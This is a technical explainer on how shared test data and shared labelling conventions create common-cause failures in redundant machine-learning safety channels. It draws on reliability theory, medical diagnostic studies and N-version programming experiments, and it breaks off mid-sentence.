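# Shared test data and ground truth as a common cause of failure in verifying redundant machine-learning channels

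## What does it mean for redundant channels to share test data and ground truth?

Redundancy in safety engineering means giving one safety function to two or more components, called channels, so that the function survives when one fails. Govardhan Rao (2026) describes redundancy as common practice in systems such as railway signalling and fire protection in nuclear plants. In newer systems, a channel may be a machine-learning model together with its sensor. An automated vehicle might have one neural network that detects people in camera images and another that detects them in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

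To test redundant channels before release, engineers need inputs to run them on and a record of the correct answers, called ground truth, to score the outputs against. Both are expensive, so teams have a reason to use the same inputs and answers for every channel. But if the ground truth is systematically wrong, the same mistake can enter each channel during development and also be present in the test results that should expose it, so redundancy gives little protection against it.

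### Why engineers use two channels, and what defeats them

In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain as their example. Its primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its secondary system is much simpler and hard-wired. The reactor shuts down if either system requests it. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the primary system was instead required to have a probability of failure on demand of at most one in a thousand. A demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down.

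A 1oo2 system misses fewer real demands than a single channel, but it may act more often when nothing is wrong, because a false alarm in either channel is enough to trigger it. In a vehicle, that means needless braking, so developers have good reason to find and eliminate detections labelled as false alarms in the test data.

Much of the appeal of two channels is that their failure probabilities multiply if they fail independently. Two channels that each fail on one demand in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million. Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed to prove that rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a formula for the number of failure-free trials required. Showing directly, at 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials.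 By the formula, two independent channels would need only about 3,700 each.

The assumption that redundant channels fail independently is weak. Littlewood and Rushby point to careful experiments in which separately built software channels did not fail independently, and they conclude that claiming a one-in-a-million failure probability for such a pair would be plainly wrong. They still think diverse channels are worth having, but the benefit is hard to quantify. Gottschalk and colleagues found a similar result with neural networks on small academic image sets. Even their most diverse networks, which had separate training data and different architectures, made errors with a correlation close to 0.6, where independent errors would give zero. Using data from different simulated sensors lowered the correlation, but not enough to achieve the promised reduction in testing.

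A coincident failure occurs when both channels are wrong on the same input, whatever the reason. Two channels may both get an input wrong simply because it is hard, without having anything else in common. A common-cause failure is more specific, because several channels fail from one shared cause. Jones, in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, separates common event failures, in which a single external event disables several systems, from common mode failures, in which two systems fail in the same way for the same reason. A flood is a common event, while a design defect present in both systems produces common mode failures, which can happen at different times. Errors in shared ground truth belong in the same category as design defects. NASA's *Software Common Cause Risk*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, includes logic errors and database errors among the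 possible causes.

The usual remedies for common cause failure are physical. Jones (2025) recommends using components with different technologies and manufacturers, separating and shielding them, and avoiding shared control, power or location, while warning that shared vulnerabilities may remain. A camera and a lidar from different makers, with separate computers and power supplies in different parts of the vehicle, would satisfy all these recommendations, but both channels could still rely on the same set of labels to define what a person looks like.

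### Training, test sets and the two meanings of "validation"

A learned channel gets its behaviour from examples, whereas programmers write the rules of a conventional one. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), data fundamentally specify what correct functioning is for a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan.

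Machine-learning teams usually divide their examples into three sets. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs come close to the recorded answers. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how confident the model must be before a detection counts. They use the test set to measure the final model. The ISO/IEC (2022) vocabulary standard defines test data as disjoint from the other two sets, meaning that the test set shares no items with them. This is a weak condition, because disjoint sets can still come from the same streets in the same week, with labels by the same people.

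Safety engineers and AI developers use the word "validation" differently. For safety engineers, as the National Academies explain, verification means checking whether a system was built correctly, to its specification, and validation means checking whether it is the right system for its safety purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses the conflict in its draft guidance for makers of AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It notes that AI developers often use "validation" for tuning a model, while the device regulations of the time defined it as confirmation, with objective evidence, that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The agency asks manufacturers not to use the word for tuning. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize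 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. Car makers face a further sense, dataset validation, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) treats as a separate activity from validating the safety of the AI system.

"Both channels passed validation" could describe a tuning step or a release decision, so two more specific terms are useful. A development test set is any data whose results developers see and act on while they build a channel, including the validation set used in machine learning. A supposedly final test set also becomes a development test set once a team changes the model in response to a bad score. An acceptance dataset serves only to decide whether a finished channel or system may go into use.

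### Where ground truth comes from

ISO/IEC defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data. According to a note to the definition, this value need not match the real world. A reference error is a case in which the recorded answer differs from the real state of affairs.

People produce many of these values by hand. For object detection, according to the National Academies, a person draws a box around each object in an image and assigns it a class, and a box can be missing, badly placed or wrongly classed. Gottschalk and colleagues report that labelling an image takes from a few minutes for boxes to 90 minutes for outlining everything in it. By their estimate, direct statistical evidence that automated perception meets a stricter-than-human safety target would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost more than a trillion euros to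 label. Other ground truth comes from instruments, such as a precise positioning receiver worn by a test pedestrian, or from a large model whose proposed labels people then correct, and these sources have errors too.

Medicine is more open than most fields about the uncertainty in ground truth. The FDA defines a reference standard as the best available representative truth about each case, and it asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in it. If clinicians supplied the answers, the FDA also asks how many there were, how much they differed, what protocol they followed, and how the manufacturer settled disagreements, a step called adjudication.

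Every label also depends on a labelling convention, the written or unwritten rules for what counts as an object, a class or a boundary. For example, someone must decide whether a cyclist is a person or a vehicle, and whether an annotator should mark a person when only a hand is visible. The answers can't be read from the pixels, and each decision then applies to every image in the set.

Conventional software has a similar problem. Littlewood and Rushby prefer to judge a channel against critical properties derived from the safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe), because detailed requirements are often wrong. They accept that the documented properties may also be wrong, so that people recognise an event as a failure only afterwards, even though it violated none of those properties. A bad labelling convention is a mistaken requirement too, but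 it is spread over thousands of pictures rather than written in one sentence that a reviewer could question.

### Sharing inputs, sharing labels, sharing a convention

"The channels share test data" can mean several things, and the errors differ.

A camera and a lidar share test inputs when they are tested on the same scenes. One recording drive, with both sensors running, supplies images for one channel and distance measurements for the other. Even if every label is correct, this sharing can do harm because of what the scenes leave out. A drive in dry weather provides no evidence about how either channel performs in rain or fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists bad weather among the weaknesses of cameras and the scattering of laser light by fog and rain among those of lidar, so this gap would hide a problem in both channels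 at once. Scenes can also contain misleading patterns. The FDA gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas, so a model can learn to detect the ruler. If the test photographs have the same rulers, the model scores well and testers are unlikely to notice why.

Individual labels can contain accidental errors. For example, if an annotator overlooks a child behind a parked car, a channel that correctly reports the child is marked as having raised a false alarm. If both channels are scored against the same bounding boxes, the error affects both scores. Such errors are mostly scattered, and a second annotator working independently will catch many of them, which is why the FDA recommends that annotators label without knowing each other's decisions.

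Careful annotators reproduce any error in the labelling convention, so their labels agree and score well on agreement checks despite the error. The error will also recur in new scenes from another city if new annotators label them under the same rules.

Channels that share labels therefore also share the scenes and the labelling convention, but channels can also share only the convention. Two companies could record in different countries, never exchange a file, and still have copied their class definitions from the same public dataset. An auditor who looks only for duplicate images would conclude that their test data are independent. In its draft, the FDA does ask for a description of the instructions that annotators received, so a reviewer can at least read them.

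### An invented example: people on the ground

Suppose a company builds a driverless tractor to move trailers around a freight yard. A camera network and a lidar network both detect people nearby, in a 1oo2 arrangement, so either network can stop the tractor. The choice of sensors is sensible. Possenti and colleagues describe cameras as rich in information about what an object is but sensitive to lighting, and lidar as accurate about shape and distance.

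The company's annotators all follow the same guideline, which includes an instruction not to mark people who are sitting or lying on the ground. The instruction came from an earlier project on predicting where pedestrians would walk, which excluded these people because they weren't about to walk.

Every standing person in the training data has a box. A driver who sits against a trailer wheel to eat lunch has none, so the training algorithm treats that part of the scene as background. Whenever the camera network reports a person there, the algorithm adjusts the network to make such a report less likely. The lidar network receives distance points instead of pixels, but the algorithm adjusts it in the same way because of the same missing box.

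Some ability to detect seated people may survive this, since a seated person looks much like a standing one from the waist up, but tuning then selects against it. The developers compare several versions of each network on the development test set, and one version still detects seated drivers. The scoring software counts each of those detections as a false alarm. Because either channel can halt the tractor, the team reasonably, given these scores, chooses a version that produces fewer false alarms.

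Suppose a separate department runs acceptance testing. It records at a different yard, hires new annotators and keeps the data away from the developers, so the scenes and labels are no longer shared. But the new annotators follow the same company guideline, which leads them to draw no box around a mechanic lying beside an axle. If both channels also miss the mechanic, the software scores both as correct. Gottschalk and colleagues define failure in their analysis as an output that differs from the ground-truth label. By that definition neither channel has failed, so the count of coincident failures stays at zero however many such mechanics the recordings contain.

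In service, the tractor also has a monitor that compares the two channels as they run and logs every disagreement for an engineer to review, a form of back-to-back testing. The comparison needs no labels, but the guideline still affects it because both networks were trained on data labeled under that guideline. When a driver sits down in the tractor's path and both networks report an empty yard, the channels agree, so the monitor logs nothing and neither channel requests a stop.

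Sometimes the lidar network will detect the driver anyway. The tractor correctly stops, and the log shows a disagreement between the channels. The engineer who reviews it sends the recording to the annotators, who consult the guideline and answer that there is no person to mark. The engineer then files the event as a lidar false alarm, to be fixed in the next version.

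## Why can a test not detect an error that its own labels contain?

In the freight yard, the scoring software counted both channels as correct when they missed the mechanic lying beside an axle, because the label left out the mechanic too. How much such matches distort a channel's score depends on how often the channel errs, how often the labels err, and how often both err on the same case. For a yes/no task, simple arithmetic gives the exact distortion from these three rates.

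### Recorded error and true error

Suppose a channel only reports whether an image contains a person. Let e be its true error rate, the share of images on which its output differs from what was in the yard. Let r be the rate of reference errors, and let b be the share of images on which the channel and the label are both wrong.

With only two possible answers, a wrong channel and a wrong label always agree. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The channel alone is wrong on e − b of the images and the label alone on r − b, so

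recorded error = (e − b) + (r − b) = e + r − 2b.

Suppose the channel is wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images (e = 2%) and the labels are wrong on 150 (r = 1.5%). If the errors are independent, the channel will also be wrong on about 2 percent of the mislabelled images, or three. The software then reports 197 real mistakes plus 147 correct outputs that it compared with a wrong label. The total is 344, a recorded error of 3.44 percent. If the channel's errors instead include every label error, all 150 mislabelled images count as correct, and the software reports only the other 50 mistakes. The recorded error is then 0.5 percent, although the channel is still wrong on 200 images.

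| Share of the label errors that the channel repeats | Images on which both are wrong | Recorded error (true error 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.50% |
| 2%, as expected from independent errors | 3 | 3.44% |
| One third | 50 | 2.50% |
| Half | 75 | 2.00% |
| All | 150 | 0.50% |

The measured error rate is too low only if the channel repeats more than half of the label errors. If it repeats fewer than half, the measured rate is too high, but it still leaves out the errors that the channel shares with the labels. A channel that repeats a third of the label errors has a measured error rate of 2.5 percent, which is higher than its true rate, but the software has still counted 50 wrong outputs as correct. A second channel trained on the same kind of labels may well be wrong on the same 50.

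If a task has more than two possible answers, the channel and the label can both be wrong and still differ. Suppose the label calls a cyclist a pedestrian and the channel reports a car. The software correctly counts an error. The score misses a channel error only when the label contains the same error, so the formula becomes e + r − b − s, where s is the share of cases in which the channel and the label give the same wrong answer.

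### Label errors that the channel does not share

Label errors unrelated to the channel are less dangerous because they raise the recorded error. They may delay a release or lead a team to reject a good channel, but they are fairly easy to find. An engineer who reviews the 344 reported failures will see 147 images in which the channel was right and the label wrong. In the fully shared case, the engineer reviews 50 reported failures, finds the label correct in each, and may conclude that the labels are excellent.

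A team that knows the rate of unrelated label errors can also correct for them. Rearranging the formula gives e = (recorded error − r) / (1 − 2r), which turns the recorded 3.44 percent back into 2 percent. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) uses the same two assumptions, a known mislabelling rate and statistical independence, to calculate how many cheaply labelled test samples are worth one perfectly labelled sample. For realistic error rates the number can be surprisingly low, so a team might do better to buy many imperfect labels than a few perfect ones.

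In *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, Su (2024) develops a correction for label errors that assumes the model's errors and the label errors are independent once the true answer is given. Su concedes that this may be a strong assumption but considers it typical, since a model usually produces its output without access to the test label. During training, however, the model may already have learned the same annotators' habits from other labels. According to *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011), if one mechanism labelled all the data, high accuracy on a supposedly independent test set may only show that a method has fitted the systematic errors well. The problem persists when language models write the labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the same generator labelled the training data and the held-out test data, so both contain the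 same kind of error.

Applying the independence correction to the fully shared case gives a true error of about minus 1 percent, an impossible result that is a useful warning that the errors are not independent. With independent errors, the recorded error can't be lower than the labels' own error rate, apart from sampling noise, so a channel with a recorded error of 0.5 percent against labels known to be 1.5 percent wrong must be repeating some of their mistakes. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error when the errors are not independent. From the formula above, a recorded error of 0.5 percent and a known r of 1.5 percent put the true error between 1 and 2 percent.

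r is hard to estimate because a team has to check a sample of labels against something more accurate. If it asks more annotators to follow the same guideline, they will confirm the labels that the guideline got wrong, so the estimate of r will be close to zero and the warning sign will not appear.

### How a better channel loses to a worse one

Developers also use test scores to choose between versions of a channel. Suppose version A is the channel above, which has a true error of 2 percent, including all the mislabelled images. Version B errs on only 0.5 percent of images, none of them mislabelled. The software counts B's 50 real mistakes plus the 150 images on which B is right and the label is wrong, so B's recorded error is 2 percent. A's recorded error is 0.5 percent, so the developers would choose A, even though it makes four times as many real mistakes as B.

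In the freight yard, version B is the network that still detects seated drivers. A flawless network would have a measured error rate of 1.5 percent, only slightly better than B's, while a network that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would have a rate of zero. A network can therefore get below 1.5 percent only by reproducing some of the labels' mistakes.

The effect matters most when channels are at least as accurate as their labels. Spam filters reached this accuracy early. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report that people misclassify 3 to 7 percent of messages, while the best filters had error rates below 0.5 percent on carefully labelled mail. In their example, 6 percent of the test labels are wrong. A filter with a true error of 0.5 percent could have a measured error anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, depending on how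 many of its errors the labels share. For a filter with twice the true error, the range is 5.0 to 7.0 percent. The ranges overlap, so the test can't reliably distinguish the filters and might rank the worse one higher. Cormack and Kołcz recommend training filters on naturally occurring labels, errors included, but testing them with more accurate ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of distortion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took a leaderboard on which 71 language models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, replaced the answer key with the answers of one model, the "judge", and compared each model's score under this key with its real accuracy. Judges tended to inflate the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer that matched the judge's wrong answer counted as correct. They marked down stronger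 models, which, like version B, got no credit for answering correctly when the judge was wrong.

A faulty test can also change a ranking without sharing any error with the candidates. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents faults that small checks would have exposed, such as a grader that did not run and a cost that the software counted twice. No check of the scoring software would help version B, because the software is working correctly.

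### Two channels with the same mistakes

Suppose the camera network and the lidar network both fail to report a person who is present in each of the 150 mislabelled scenes, where the label also omits the person. Each network also makes 50 other mistakes, independently of the other network.

Both networks fail on the same 150 of the 10,000 scenes. Their separate mistakes, 50 per network, also overlap by chance on an average of 0.25 scenes (50 × 50 / 10,000). The true rate of coincident failure is therefore about 1.5 percent. The scoring software counts all 150 shared failures as correct for both networks, so it records only the chance overlap, a rate of about 0.0025 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 600.

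The result also looks like good evidence of independence. Each network has a recorded error rate of 0.5 percent, so independent errors would coincide in 0.0025 percent of cases, which is what the test found. A team that measured the correlation between the two networks' recorded errors, instead of assuming independence, would get a figure close to zero, although the correlation between their true errors is about 0.75. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.6 between diverse networks, but this is also a correlation of recorded errors, because they defined an error as a difference from the label.

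Comparing the channels as they run avoids the labels but not the shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse two language models that judge the same list of claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

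p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The joint error rate can vary widely even when the individual error rates are fixed. In an example from the paper, models with error rates of 10 and 5 percent have a joint error rate of 0.5 percent if their errors are independent and 5 percent if they overlap completely. The paper also gives the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing as one minus the ratio of the joint error rate to the smaller individual rate, which is zero when the errors overlap completely.

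The same algebra applies to the camera and the lidar. Each has a true error rate of 2 percent and they fail together on 1.5 percent of scenes, so the networks disagree on only about a quarter of either one's errors. Over 10,000 scenes in service, the monitor would log about 100 disagreements, nearly all from mistakes that one network made alone. It would not log the 150 scenes in which both networks missed a person.

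Adding more channels of the same kind does not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses panels of automated judges and shows that their scores and disagreements can't identify an error that all the judges share. Identifying it requires an external anchor or further assumptions about the structure of the errors, and both are hard to get for a finished pair of channels.

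### More test cases and more annotators

Testing on more images, as engineers often do when they doubt a result, narrows the confidence interval around the recorded error but does not correct the labels. With 10,000 images and 50 recorded failures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.64 percent. With a million images and the same failure rate, it runs from 0.49 to 0.51 percent. The channel's true error of 2 percent is well outside both intervals.

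A confidence interval describes how much the result would vary if someone collected another sample of images and labelled it in the same way. The new labels would contain the same kinds of errors at the same rate. A larger test estimates the visible errors more precisely and may reveal rare ones that a small test missed. But it still estimates e + r − 2b rather than e, however many images it includes.

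Another common response is to have several annotators label each image and take a vote, which removes isolated mistakes but not errors caused by a guideline they all follow. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for a panel of k evaluators whose biases have a correlation of ρ: the panel removes bias about as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent evaluators would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve evaluators remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel is much more consistent than a single member but almost as biased.

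### The same problem in medical diagnostics

Medical researchers evaluate a new test by comparing it with a reference standard, such as a laboratory culture or an expert's reading of a scan. They report sensitivity, the share of sick patients the test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The reference standard is often imperfect, and it may misclassify the same patients as the new test. For example, a light infection leaves few parasites in a sample, so two tests that look for parasites tend to miss the same patients.

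*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a constructed example to show how this inflates a result. Of 100 sick patients, the reference standard detects 50 and the new test detects 80, so the new test's true sensitivity is 80 percent. The reference standard never gives a false alarm. If the two tests err independently, the new test detects 40 of the 50 patients that the reference detects, and its apparent sensitivity is also 80 percent. If their results among sick patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of those 50, and its apparent sensitivity rises to 96 percent. It still detects 80 of the 100 sick patients, but more of the patients it misses are ones the reference also missed, and the sensitivity calculation excludes them.

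When tests do not share the errors of an imperfect reference, it can make good tests look less accurate than they are. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* describes this for tests of campylobacter, a bacterium that causes gut infections. The usual reference, growing the bacterium in culture, misses a fair number of infections. When a newer test correctly detected one of these, it appeared to give a false alarm. Using culture as the reference therefore led researchers to underestimate the sensitivity and specificity of all the newer tests.

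When a test and its reference share errors, the measured accuracy can be too high or too low. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that the direction of the bias depends on how common the disease is, how accurate the test is and how strongly the errors are linked. In one example, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. Measured sensitivity is then too high when the disease is common but too low when it is rare. With a rare disease, most of the patients whom the reference labels as sick are healthy, and the test's measured sensitivity falls each time it correctly clears one of them. Similarly, in the yes/no formula, a channel's score is too high only if the channel repeats more than half of the label errors.

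Statisticians have developed corrections for imperfect references, but these need information that is often missing. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two established methods. Both require the reference's sensitivity and specificity, so someone must already have measured the reference against a better one.

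Dental X-rays are the medical case closest to a trained channel and its labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference was an expert's reading of the same image the model received. If a lesion does not show up in the image, the expert and the model both miss it, and the study counts the model as correct.

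Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish this problem from incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under evaluation becomes part of the reference. Researchers can prevent incorporation bias by hiding the model's output from the expert. Hiding the output does not prevent errors that come from the image the expert and the model share. Detecting those errors requires a reference based on information that the model did not use.

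They also calculate that if experts find only 27 percent of the real lesions, a model that simply reproduces their labels could have a measured sensitivity of 90 percent against those labels but detect only about 26 percent of the real lesions. No published model is known to behave exactly like this, and a model that picks up signs the experts ignore would do better. But one commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent in a study that used readings of the same X-rays as the reference, and 47.9 percent in a study that used three-dimensional scans read by specialists who did not know the other results. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the drop. The scans are an imperfect reference too. In human cadavers, they showed 89 percent of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed, compared with 27 percent for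 a single digital X-ray.

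## What happens when both channels are debugged and accepted on one test set?

In the freight yard, wrong labels hid a weakness that both networks had. Two channels can also keep the same weakness when every label is right, because developers can only correct failures that their test inputs trigger. Recordings made only in dry weather, for example, will not reveal that both networks tend to miss people in heavy rain.

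Software engineers met this problem decades ago in conventional programs, and most of the theory comes from their work.

### Separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation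 in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote 48 programs that passed an acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of them made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points as the smallest circle around them, when a smaller one can exist. Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures,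 so outvoting it produced much of the gain. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the mean of θ plus the variance of θ, so failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose each of the hardest 1 percent of inputs causes a tenth of all programs to fail, and no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on one input in a thousand. Two programs fail together on an average of one input in ten thousand, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller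 (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that use different development methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together even less often than independent ones would.

### One test suite or two

These models describe finished programs and don't account for how testing changes them. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, add testing to the model. For most of their analysis, they assume that testers recognise every failure and that developers then remove its cause without introducing new faults.

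A test suite here is the set of inputs on which developers debug a channel. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a channel still fails on input x after debugging on suite t. The same procedure could have produced other suites, for example if a recording campaign had taken place in a different week. Let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the suites the procedure could produce.

If each channel has its own independently drawn suite, the probability that both fail on x is

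ζ(x)².

If both channels use the same suite t, the probability is ξ(x, t)² for that suite. Averaging over all possible suites gives

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is a randomly drawn suite. The second term appears because the average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. It is zero only if every suite would leave the same chance of failure on x, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic.

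Suppose x is a scene with a person crossing the freight yard in heavy rain. Half of all possible recording campaigns include enough rain to expose the networks' weakness in this scene, and the developers then remove it. After the other half, each network has a 0.2 chance of missing the person. The average chance over all campaigns, ζ(x), is 0.1.

With separate campaigns, both networks miss the person with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a shared campaign, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if the campaign is dry and zero otherwise. Each case occurs half of the time, so the average is 0.02. The increase of 0.01 is the variance of one network's miss probability across campaigns. Sharing doubles the average risk because one dry campaign leaves the weakness in both networks, whereas separate campaigns would both have to be dry. In any one project the company records only one shared campaign,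 so the actual probability is either zero or 0.04.

Channels tested on separate suites still do not fail independently. Some inputs remain harder than others after testing, which causes the extra coincident failures that Eckhardt and Lee describe. A shared suite adds further coincident failures.

Sharing a test suite does relatively more harm as testing becomes more thorough. Suppose two programs contain the same fault, which makes them fail on 419 of every million inputs, as the worst trios of AI-written programs did. A random suite of 200 inputs misses this fault 92 percent of the time, so the probability that it remains in both programs is 92 percent if they share a suite and 85 percent if they have separate ones. A suite of 5,000 inputs misses the fault only 12 percent of the time, so the probability falls to 12 percent with a shared suite and 1.5 percent with separate ones.

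An acceptance test on the suite used for debugging will not reveal faults that the suite missed. After perfect debugging, both channels pass every test in it. If the suite contains only dry-weather tests, both networks would therefore pass acceptance even if they both miss people in rain. This is one reason to keep acceptance data away from developers. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 acceptance tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them and made the programs look more independent than they were.

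### When a shared suite is the better choice

Popov and Littlewood do not recommend separate suites in every case. If the teams use different development methods, A and B, the probability that both channels fail on x after testing on a shared suite becomes

ζ_A(x) ζ_B(x) + Cov(ξ_A(x, T), ξ_B(x, T)).

The covariance is negative if suites that work well for one channel tend to work badly for the other. Suppose darkness makes the person in the yard hard for the camera to detect, and fog makes the person hard for the lidar to detect. Half of all campaigns contain many dark scenes but little fog, so they fix the camera network and leave the lidar network with a 0.2 chance of failure. The other half do the reverse. A shared campaign always fixes one network, so the two never fail together on this scene. With separate campaigns, they fail together with probability 0.01.

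Popov and Littlewood acknowledge that it is unclear how often this happens in practice. It seems more likely for a camera and a lidar than for two programs that read the same numbers. But many gaps in a recording affect both sensors. For example, if a recording campaign includes no children, neither network is tested on children.

Sharing can also be better when tests are expensive to make but cheap to run, because a team with the budget for two suites can merge them and debug both channels on all the tests. In the rain example, a merged suite misses the weakness only if both halves do, which happens a quarter of the time. The probability that both networks miss the person is therefore 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, the same as with separate suites, but each network's own chance of failure falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Popov and Littlewood write that the separate suites could match the merged one only if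 the second half of the testing found no faults. That is slightly too strong, because in the rain example the second half does find faults and the probability that both networks fail is still the same. Under their assumptions, though, the merged suite is never worse, and it is better if the two channels have different weaknesses.

They thought that running the tests would usually be the larger expense. For perception networks, the larger expense is more likely to be labelling, since labelling an image takes far longer than running a network on it. That is a good reason to pool the data for debugging. But a team that debugs on all its data has none left for an acceptance test.

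### Imperfect oracles and back-to-back testing

A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an output is right. For a learned channel, the oracle is usually the labels. When the oracle or the repairs are imperfect, Popov and Littlewood can only give bounds. If testing never introduces new faults, the channels will be no better than a perfect oracle would have made them and no worse than they were before testing. In the rain example, the probability of coincident failure with a shared suite is therefore between 0.02 and 0.04.

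Reference errors can invalidate the upper bound, because a network that learns from wrong labels may get worse. Popov and Littlewood briefly discuss a similar case, in which all teams receive the same wrong instruction about an ambiguous requirement and every channel then fails on every input the instruction affects. They leave the detailed modelling to future work. Even a correct clarification can act like a small shared test suite, because it removes the same misunderstanding from every channel. Knight and Leveson took care to separate their acceptance tests, but they sent clarifications to all the students when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification.

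Back-to-back testing flags only disagreements between the channels. It needs no oracle, so large tests take much less work. Knight and Leveson note that advocates of dual programming made this argument in the 1980s, and that two earlier experiments had accepted outputs as correct whenever both programs agreed.

How well the method works depends on whether the channels give the same wrong answer when both fail. If their wrong answers always differ, the comparison reveals every failure and is as good as a perfect oracle. If their wrong answers are always identical, it reveals only the inputs on which one channel fails alone. Popov and Littlewood conclude that, in this worst case, testing makes each channel more reliable but does not improve the system, because the other channel was already right on every input where the developers fixed a failure.

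The worst case is normal for a channel that only reports whether a person is present, because two networks that miss the same person give the same wrong answer. The camera and lidar networks in the previous section each fail on 2 percent of scenes and fail together on about 1.5 percent. Perfect back-to-back testing and repair would reduce each network's failure rate to about 1.5 percent, but both would still miss a person in the same scenes. Because they would then always agree, comparing them further would reveal no more errors.

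### How testing changes the share of common faults

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, counts faults instead of calculating a failure probability for each input. The model has a fixed pool of mistakes that developers tend to make, and mistake i enters each channel independently with probability s(i). The common-fault proportion, β, is the share of one channel's faults that the other channel has too. Before testing, its expected value is

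β = Σ s(i)² / Σ s(i).

Suppose testing leaves a fraction f of the faults in each channel. If it removes the same faults from both channels in the same order, as it would with a common test set, the proportion of faults that are shared, β, stays about the same. This assumes that the order is unrelated to how common each mistake is, so testing removes shared and unique faults at equal rates. If testing instead removes faults from each channel at random, a shared fault survives in both channels with probability f², while any given fault survives in one channel with probability f, so the proportion falls to fβ. Bishop gets about the same result when testing removes faults at random from one channel and in a fixed order from the other.

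Suppose each channel starts with 100 faults, of which 10 are common to both, and testing removes 90 percent, leaving 10 in each channel. If testing removes faults in the same order in both channels, one of the remaining faults is common, but if it removes them at random, the average number in common is only 0.1.

From this, Bishop concludes that a common test strategy need not make diverse programs less effective, which seems to contradict the finding that a shared suite raises the risk of coincident failure. But Bishop compares the channels before and after testing, whereas Popov and Littlewood compare a shared suite with separate ones. Applied to the rain example, the two models give the same numbers:

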